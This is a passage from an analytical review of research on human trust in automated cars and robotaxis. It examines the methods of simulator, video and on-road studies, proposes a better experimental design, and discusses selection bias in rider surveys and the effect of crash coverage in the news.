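| Safety | 4.58 | 4.16 |
| Car's performance | 3.42 | 4.35 |

The data were about three times as likely if the setting had no effect on trust as if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect. But participants felt less safe on the road and thought the car drove much better there. Smoother driving may have raised their trust while real traffic lowered it, leaving the average about the same. The road ratings are also ambiguous because participants knew that a researcher was driving. One admitted forgetting to pretend that the driver was an AI.

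Participants' behavior also suggests that they took the danger less seriously than they would have in real life. At the first crossing, 11 participants told the car to go while a virtual pedestrian was about to step out, which led to six virtual collisions. Bu and colleagues don't expect these participants to run over real people. Several participants said that their decisions mattered more on the road, although the pedestrians were also virtual there.

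Other evidence is more limited. *Effectiveness and User Perception of an In-Vehicle Voice Warning for Hypoglycemia* reports that participants trusted a spoken warning about low blood sugar more in simulated driving than in real driving. However, the simulated and real drives took place in separate studies, and network delays affected the warning on the road. A review cited by Bu and colleagues found only 44 studies comparing simulated with real driving among more than 21,000 publications on driving simulation. Only half of the simulators were valid, and some were valid for one measure but not another.

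These comparisons don't settle Premise 2. Neither Morgan's team nor Bu's included a video condition or deliberately made the automation fail. They compared average trust in competent driving, whereas Premise 2 requires that an error on a screen affects trust in much the same way as an error in a real car. A simulator could produce the same average trust as a real car but a very different response to errors.

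### Putting something at stake

*Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience*, a study of people in a Tesla Model X, argues that simulators may not change people's trust and behaviour the way perceiving real risk does. Researchers can't ethically put people in serious danger, so they look for substitutes for real risk.

Studies usually use money to give mistakes a consequence, as Ebinger and colleagues did in their high-risk drive. But participants can lose only a small sum, and the prospect of losing it may make them careful without making them afraid. A video study could also use money, by letting viewers bet part of their payment on whether the car will get through the next junction without help. Viewers would then have to act on their beliefs before seeing the outcome.

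*Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* tests a different substitute. Participants work with automation at various heights in virtual reality, where a mistake can make them fall. Fear of heights probably resembles fear of a crash more than the prospect of losing a few dollars does, although the fall is virtual.

A simulator experiment published in 2016 took its method from the trust fall, an exercise in which someone falls backwards into colleagues' arms. The researchers argued that participants in trust studies should face an apparent threat to themselves, because much earlier work had treated them as outside observers with nothing to fear. Forty-two drivers first went through five situations, such as a road without lane markings, that showed them what the automation could do. Then another car cut in sharply. The researchers had made a collision impossible, and they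 took it as a sign of trust if a driver did not intervene.

Thirty of the 42 drivers took evasive action. Afterwards, the researchers asked all 42 whether they had expected the car to handle the situation. Of the 17 who said yes, 15 had intervened, compared with 15 of the 25 who said they had expected to take control. Those who said yes had therefore relied on the car less (p = .047).

The researchers took mismatches like this as a reason to measure behaviour as well as opinions, which is sensible. But the drivers answered after they knew what had happened, and steering away from a car that cuts in may be a reflex, whatever the driver thinks of the automation. Every participant was in the driving seat, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have behaved differently as observers.

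Removing danger could bias the 2025 experiment in either direction. An abrupt turn is more frightening from inside the car than on a monitor, so the clips may understate the effect of errors. They may understate the effect of prior risk beliefs even more, because someone who believes that automated cars injure people has reason to worry about the next junction only when riding in one.

### One clip for each condition

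Avetisyan and colleagues used one recording to represent driving with errors and one to represent driving without them. The error clip is probably a well-known video from Arizona. BBC's *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help* reports a ride with the same closed lane, incorrect remote guidance and blocked road, in which the car also twice drove away from roadside assistance. Joel Johnson, the passenger who posted the video, called the episode "the exception to the rule" and complained that people were ignoring 53 other videos in which the car worked fine.

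The two clips differed in much more than errors. The error clip showed cones, road workers, a support call and a display with wrong information about the trip. In the error-free clip, the display and the company's app gave clear information, and the cabin was quiet and spacious. A viewer could prefer the error-free ride for any of these reasons. People were also partly to blame for the problems in the error clip, since the support team gave incorrect guidance.

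Trust can vary between scenes even when nothing goes wrong. *An Online Study to Explore Trust in Highly Automated Vehicle* (2021) found that trust changed during simulated drives with no critical events. In Morgan and colleagues' simulator, average trust ranged from 7.39 to 8.37 across turns in which the vehicle always gave way when it should. Different driving errors can also affect trust differently. In the small study by Li, Hu and colleagues, aggressive driving clearly lowered trust, while hesitant driving did not.

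Adding participants doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that average trust varies between clips of the same kind with a standard deviation of s. If researchers use m clips of each kind, the choice of clips alone gives the difference between the two kinds a standard error of

s√(2/m)

This expression doesn't include the number of participants. If s is half a point, which is only a guess, the standard error is 0.71 with one clip of each kind and 0.22 with ten of each. The published interval for the clip's effect, 1.61 to 2.09, reflects only the uncertainty in the difference between these two recordings. With the same guess for s, the interval for the difference between rides with and without errors in general would be about 0.4 to 3.3.

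Errors almost certainly lower trust on average, since many other studies also found that they do. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the claim that experience outweighs prior belief depends on that size.

### Seeing both clips

Every participant watched both clips and answered the same questions after each. By the second clip, they could probably guess that the researchers were comparing a bad ride with a good one, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Even those who didn't guess may have judged the second ride against the first. A smooth trip may look better after a quarter of an hour of confusion at a construction site than it would to someone who had seen nothing else.

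Varying the order doesn't remove this contrast. Let G and E be the ratings people would give the good ride and the ride with errors if they watched only one, and let c be the amount by which contrast pushes the second rating away from the first. People who see the errors first give ratings of E and then G + c. The others give G and then E − c. With equal numbers in each order, the average difference is

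(G + c/2) − (E − c/2) = G − E + c

The 1.85-point effect still includes all of c. If c were 0.4 points, the effect without contrast would be 1.45 points. However, c could also be negative, because distrust left over from the first clip might lower the rating of a good second ride.

Studies that show each person only one kind of performance give mixed evidence about how much contrast matters. In the 2022 survey by Avetisian and colleagues, STS-AD scores differed by about 0.9 standard deviations between people who watched a crash and people who watched successes, compared with 2.3 in the 2025 experiment. But Scharowski and colleagues, who also used separate groups, found a difference of 2.8 on the same scale, so a large effect evidently doesn't require contrast. Avetisyan and colleagues could check for a contrast effect in their existing data by comparing the roughly 35 people who saw the error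 clip first with the roughly 35 who saw the other clip first.

In Bu and colleagues' study, six people who had waited for every pedestrian in the first session chose not to wait in the second, and one of them ran over a virtual pedestrian. They may have learned that nothing bad would happen, or grown impatient.

### A design that separates experience from expectation

A better experiment would ask participants, some weeks before the main session, to estimate how often automated and human-driven cars crash and how badly people get hurt, and to say how sure they are. Researchers would then not have to guess what participants believed beforehand or how firmly. The extra session costs money, and some participants will not return. The questions could also prompt people to read about robotaxis, so the researchers might ask only a random half and check whether the other half responds differently.

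In the main session, the researchers would randomly assign people to receive alarming, reassuring or no information, all of it accurate, and then to experience good or bad driving. They would repeat the questions about crashes straight after the information. Random assignment prevents enthusiasts from ending up mostly in one group, but a belief formed ten minutes earlier may be weak. The researchers should therefore also recruit people who already hold strong views. Comparing those people would show how much a drive changes long-held beliefs, although they will differ in other ways too, and the sample would have to be larger.

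Matched clips would remove the differences in route, traffic and weather. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes a workable method. Researchers recorded automated drives in a simulator and showed them online to 239 people, varying the car's reliability from person to person. A new study could record 20 road situations twice each, once with the car handling the situation and once with it making an error, and show each participant a random selection. This would take a lot of preparation, and simulated footage looks less real than a recording of a robotaxi. Short scenes would also leave out long breakdowns like the one in the construction zone.

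The main analysis would use only the first set of clips each person watched, which removes contrast between sets and gives people less chance to guess the purpose. This would make the estimate of the effect of driving less precise, so the researchers would need even more participants than the larger groups already required to detect a modest effect of information.

Participants would answer the same general trust questionnaire before the information, after the clips and again about six weeks later. The delayed measurement would remove the timing advantage that driving had in 2025. In the meantime, some participants will drop out, perhaps especially those who care least about automated cars, and others will see news or take a ride, so the design would also need a comparison group that watches an unrelated film.

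Participants in this experiment would face no risk, so a smaller sample should repeat it in a simulator and then in a real car on a closed track. *The first impression counts*, a 2019 study by Hartwich and colleagues, has already combined those two settings to follow how trust and acceptance develop. On a track, a car could hesitate or stop in the wrong place at low speed, but it could not safely do the things passengers fear most. Even an expensive version of the experiment would therefore leave the effect of a dangerous error unknown.

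Six weeks later, the researchers could offer each participant a choice between a robotaxi voucher and an ordinary taxi voucher. If experience lastingly outweighs prior belief, participants who saw the same driving should still give similar trust ratings and make similar choices, even if they started with very different beliefs. If they had only set those beliefs aside while rating a clip, their ratings and choices should differ according to their original beliefs.

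## Experience and belief among people who use automated cars on the road

Researchers have measured drivers' trust before and after they used automation in real traffic. These studies used cars with adaptive cruise control or Level 2 assistance, which the driver had to supervise throughout. For driverless cars, a large 2026 survey compares people who have taken a ride with people who haven't. However, people who book a robotaxi probably trusted it more than most to begin with.

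### Trust before and after a real drive

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, followed the 15 drivers whose trust rose over ten trips with adaptive cruise control. Trust levelled off after the fifth trip, when each driver had covered 185 km in about three and a half hours, and did not decline afterward.

The rise in trust fitted the power law of learning, in which early practice brings large gains and later practice brings smaller and smaller ones. The influence of starting beliefs would fade more slowly under a power law than under the exponential equation for trust. Suppose that half of the gap between a driver's starting and final trust has closed by the second trip. By the tenth trip, an exponential curve leaves 0.2% of the gap, while a power law in which the gap is proportional to 1/n, where n is the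 trip number, leaves 10%. However, an average of several exponential curves with different speeds can look like a power law, so the group's curve does not show how any one driver's trust changed, or whether the drivers who started with the least trust still had the least at the end.

*Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) was a larger study that measured trust in particular situations. The participants were employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry who had never been in a Level 2 car. Each drove one for about 20 minutes on a motorway, an urban road and a rural road, and also rode as a passenger. Before the session, right after it and two weeks later, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted such a car to handle each of 12 situations without their taking over. The table shows the seven situations in which the average rating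 of the 106 people analysed changed significantly right after the drive. The last row is calculated from the published figures.

| Situation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping lane and distance on a motorway | 4.21 | 4.62 | 4.43 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 3.49 | 4.04 | 3.87 |
| Curve on a motorway | 3.63 | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Motorway at night | 3.61 | 3.28 | 3.26 |
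| Heavy rain | 2.96 | 2.57 | 2.71 |
| Lane ends | 2.93 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Deer crosses the road | 2.69 | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Average of all 12 situations | 3.29 | 3.10 | 3.02 |

Trust rose where the cars performed well and fell in several situations they could not handle. The gap between the most and least trusted of the 12 situations widened from 2.20 points to 2.77, so drivers distinguished more sharply between situations. A single overall score would have fallen by only 0.19 points, hiding most of these changes.

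The cars sometimes strayed out of their lane on tight bends, and most drivers experienced this. Their trust in the car on curves was still low two weeks later. In the simulator experiments, trust recovered within minutes of a malfunction, but those drivers then saw the car drive well, and they rated their trust in it as a whole. A visible error may lower trust for longer in the situation where it happened than in the car overall.

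Driving may not have caused all of these changes. None of the participants encountered a deer or drove at night, yet their trust fell for both. Walker and colleagues suggest that experience helped drivers draw conclusions about situations they had not encountered. But the session began with a presentation on partial automation, and an expert sat beside the driver and explained the car's functions. The expert may have told drivers that none of the cars could detect animals. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of driving from that of the explanations, a problem in many laboratory studies too.

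Another Dutch study found no clear change. Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota Corolla around Delft and Rotterdam for about an hour, using adaptive cruise control and steering support for part of the drive. The table gives their ratings as percentages of the scale's range.

| Drivers | Trust before | Trust after | Perceived risk before | Perceived risk after |
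|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 new to adaptive cruise control | 66.3 | 71.8 | 37.8 | 32.5 |
| 18 who had used it | 61.7 | 60.7 | 38.5 | 35.4 |

None of these changes was significant, but the study was too small to show that trust stayed the same. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval for the change in trust that runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 8, and a rise of that size would be half a point on a seven-point scale.

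During the drive, drivers' steering conflicted with that of the steering support about three times a minute, and drivers largely rejected the statement that the automation always acted appropriately. But those who had more of these conflicts did not report significantly less trust afterwards. Perhaps they did not count the conflicts as errors, since the support cannot keep the car in its lane without the driver's help.

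### Whether initial beliefs still predicted trust

An average that stays the same can conceal people swapping places. To find out whether initial beliefs lasted, researchers need the correlation between each person's first and last ratings. Stapel and colleagues do not give one in their results, but it can be estimated from their other figures. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of trust before and after the drive, and s_c is the standard deviation of individual changes, the correlation is

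r = (s₁² + s₂² − s_c²)/(2·s₁·s₂)

Pooling the two groups gives standard deviations of 11.4 and 17.4 percentage points. The test comparing the groups' changes implies that s_c was about 15.4, so

r = (11.4² + 17.4² − 15.4²)/(2 × 11.4 × 17.4) ≈ 0.49

Trust before the drive therefore accounted for about a quarter of the variation in trust afterwards. With 30 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.15 to 0.73, but it excludes zero. For perceived risk, the same method gives a correlation of about 0.3, with an interval that includes zero. The rating of perceived risk before the drive is the study's closest measure of prior risk belief, so the evidence that such beliefs lasted through the hour is weak.

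The ministry study gives a similar result. If its test statistics are treated as ordinary t-values, the correlations between ratings before and just after the drive were roughly 0.1 to 0.5 in the seven situations where ratings changed. This estimate is crude, and each rating came from a single question, which is less reliable than a full questionnaire and so lowers the correlations. Other researchers could calculate the exact values from the public data.

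These correlations don't establish that initial beliefs caused later trust. Some people give generous ratings on every questionnaire, and someone who generally trusts machines will tend to score high both times.

The spread of trust ratings in the Delft study is also hard to reconcile with the idea that experience replaces belief. Among the drivers new to adaptive cruise control, the standard deviation rose from 7.4 to 16.8 percentage points after an hour of driving the same car on much the same route. Their ratings should have become more alike if the drive had pulled everyone towards the level of trust that the car deserved. These drivers may have given cautious, middling answers at first and formed real opinions only on the road. With 12 drivers, a few unusual people could have produced much of the increase.

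Longer use seems to improve people's understanding of a system, which is different from their trust in it. In *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022) followed 39 people who had recently bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Over about six months, the owners took the same knowledge test six times and rated their confidence in their answers. They had to judge, for example, whether it was true that the system may not correctly detect stopped vehicles. Scores improved, mainly because owners learned more about the system's limits.

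Beggiato's drivers, by contrast, forgot some of the limits in the manual, but they had started with accurate knowledge, whereas many owners learn by trial and error. The owners may also have learned from repeating the test, since a question about stopped vehicles could prompt someone to look up the answer. The study can't show what owners believed before they had any experience, because some had already had their cars for up to six weeks when they joined. Their test scores also didn't predict how they handled difficult situations in a simulator at the end of the study.

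Carney and colleagues cite several studies in which drivers' understanding became more realistic with use, whatever they had believed at first. Trust does not always converge in the same way. In Beggiato's simulator experiment, drivers who had read an idealised description came to understand the system better, but their trust continued to fall.

### What people believe before they ride

Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February. Only 5% said they had ever ridden in a driverless car, and 71% said they would be "not too" or "not at all" comfortable doing so.

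Rides in automated cars are also rare in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates. USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents between 20 February and 10 May. In it, 5% said they had used an autonomous ride-hailing service such as Waymo in the past year, and about 28% said they had used one with a driver, such as Uber or Lyft.

The survey also asked how safe people felt from accidents or injuries, and from harassment or crime, in different kinds of transport. Only 9% rated autonomous vehicles safe or very safe from accidents, compared with 12% for ride-hailing with a driver (not a significant difference) and 27% for private vehicles. For harassment and crime, the figure for autonomous vehicles was 23%, second only to private vehicles. People evidently judge these dangers separately rather than simply liking or disliking the cars. They can work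 out without taking a ride that a driverless car has no driver to harass them, but they can't work out its crash risk that way.

British attitudes are similar. On 29 January, YouGov (2026) asked 5,168 adults in Britain how willing they would be to ride in a fully driverless car if such cars were allowed on British roads. If the published percentages follow the usual order of answers, 23% were willing and 68% unwilling. In November, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* described Britons as the most wary, with 73% uneasy. According to AutoSpies' *The Verdict Is In And The Brits Lead The World* (2026), this figure refers to driverless cars being allowed on British roads. The other countries were France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Singapore, Spain and the United States. Singapore stood out, with 43% giving a positive opinion.

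These questions measure different things. Someone may be willing to ride in a robotaxi but uneasy about meeting one while cycling, so the 68% and the 73% do not show that British opinion hardened during 2026.

American opinion may have moved the other way. In October, Broderick (2026) reported for Scripps News, in *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*, that Americans may be warming to self-driving cars. Gallup found that confidence in the cars' safety had fallen since 2018, although more people expected them to be common within five years. Both could be right if confidence fell for years before starting to recover.

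### Why riders are more comfortable than other people

In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had taken a driverless ride were very or extremely comfortable with the idea of riding, while only 5% of people who had never taken one felt that way. This comparison alone does not show that the ride caused the eightfold difference.

But people choose whether to ride. Suppose the few who try a robotaxi already rated their trust at 6 out of 7 the day before, while the rest of the population rated theirs at 3.5. If the ride changes nothing, a survey taken the next day will still find a gap of 2.5 points. In general,

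observed gap = average effect of the ride on riders + gap that existed before the ride

and a survey that asks each person once gives only the sum.

The Pew figures are compatible with a ride having no effect on comfort. Comfortable riders make up about 2% of adults (40% of the 5% who have ridden), and comfortable non-riders make up about 4.7% (5% of the 93% who have not). If riding changed nobody's comfort, about 30% of comfortable people chose to ride, compared with about 3% of everyone else. Selection alone would therefore explain the gap in comfort between riders and non-riders if comfortable people were about nine times as likely to take a ride.

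A ratio that large is plausible because some groups differ this much in how often they ride. In *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala asked 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026, "Have you ridden in an autonomous vehicle?"

| Group | Share who had ridden |
|---|---|
| Aged 25–44 | 12.8% |
| Aged 65 or over | 1.1% |
| Graduate degree | 18.1% |
| Some college or associate degree | 3.1% |
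| Highest household income | 12.6% |
| Lowest household income | 3.4% |
| Men | 10.2% |
| Women | 4.1% |

The groups that ride more also report more comfort with the cars. For example, adults with graduate degrees were roughly three times as likely to feel comfortable as those with a high school education or less. Researchers can adjust for education, age and income, but people who match on all three may still differ in how much they trust machines, and those with more trust are more likely to book a ride.

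Comparing places avoids part of this problem, because few people move to a city for its robotaxis. InsideEVs reports a survey in which women chose which concerned them more, the safety of autonomous vehicles or the risk of harassment or assault by human drivers. Autonomous vehicles were the greater concern for 56% of women in areas that Waymo serves and 69% elsewhere. This 13-percentage-point gap is much smaller than the one between riders and non-riders in the Pew survey, but the two questions differ, and most women in Waymo's areas may never have taken a ride. Residents of those areas may also have been more open to the technology before the cars arrived.

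A randomised offer would separate the effect of riding from the choice to ride. Suppose a company offers a free ride to a random half of 2,000 residents. In the following month, 30% of those with the offer ride, as do 5% of those without it, and average trust is 0.2 points higher in the group with the offer. That average must include the people who turned the offer down. The offer caused an extra 25% of the group to ride, so the ride raised those people's trust by an average of

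0.2/(0.30 − 0.05) = 0.8 points

as long as the offer affected trust only by leading people to ride. A voucher that also made people think well of the company would break this assumption. The result would also apply only to people whom a free ride can persuade, and not to those who would refuse at any price.

### Riders who do not come back

People also choose whether to ride again. Suppose 100 people with an average trust of 5 out of 7 take their first robotaxi ride. For 80 of them it goes well and their trust rises to 5.5, while the other 20 have a bad ride and fall to 3. Average trust is still exactly 5. If 15 of the 20 then stop using the service, the average among the 85 remaining users is

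(80 × 5.5 + 5 × 3)/85 = 5.35

A survey of current customers would suggest that riding had raised trust, although across all 100 people it had not. This bias grows if dissatisfied users keep leaving after bad rides. The survey would also make the cars' visible errors look less harmful than they are, because it would miss the people most affected by them.

A survey's wording determines whether people who gave up on automated cars count as users. Pew asked whether people had ever ridden in one, so someone who gave up after one bad trip still counts as a rider. The USC question covered only the past year, so anyone who gave up earlier would count as a non-user.

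Studies that follow the same people over time avoid comparing riders with non-riders, but they can still lose participants. Walker and colleagues excluded 60 of their 166 participants for not completing all three questionnaires. If those 60 people's trust in the car on curves had not changed, the average fall just after the drive would have been 0.52 points instead of 0.82. Their trust would have had to rise by about 1.4 points on a five-point scale to cancel the fall completely, which is hard to imagine after driving the same cars. Missing participants could more easily cancel the smaller changes.

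### Crashes in the news

Even regular passengers will almost never experience a serious failure. The IIHS found a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo. At that rate, someone who takes two five-mile rides a week would be in a crash about once every 1,500 years.

Passengers may see smaller failures, such as a car hesitating for two minutes at a closed lane, often enough to learn how common they are. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) explains that the IIHS limited its count of Waymo's crashes to those that police would normally attend, so the count leaves out these failures. People can therefore learn about clumsy driving and awkward stops from experience, but for serious crashes they have to rely on what others tell them.

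The number of crashes journalists can report rises with the fleet's total mileage. At Waymo's rate, a fleet driving 5 million miles a week would have about six crashes of this kind weekly. If the fleet doubled, there would be about 13, though each ride would be as safe as before. Readers who overlooked the extra miles would conclude that the cars were getting more dangerous. This might help explain why confidence in the cars' safety has fallen since 2018, though much else has changed since then.

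Many people distrust driverless cars without having ridden in one. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries, most of which had no robotaxi service at the time, and found that 57% of adults were uncomfortable riding in a driverless car. This discomfort can come from news reports, friends, films or a general wariness of machines, and researchers can't separate these sources with an opinion survey. More than 93% of the variation in attitudes was between people in the same country, so national headlines alone can't explain what people believe, although two people in one country may read very different news.

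Publicity can also make people trust a car too much. Walker and colleagues suspect that the media, dealers and manufacturers had led their participants to overestimate Level 2 cars, and mention that Tesla's website advertised "Full Self-Driving Hardware on All Cars". They did not ask participants what they had read, so this is a guess.

Researchers could study in London how riding in automated cars affects such beliefs. In a June 2026 survey of 1,053 residents, 42% opposed the use of autonomous passenger vehicles in the city and 29% supported it, according to the London Assembly. Their most common worry, which 48% mentioned, was how the vehicles would respond to unexpected situations such as emergencies. AutoSpies reports that the city's transport authority licensed robotaxis in August. Interviewing the same residents again, including those who never ride or who stop after one trip, would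 show whose beliefs had changed.
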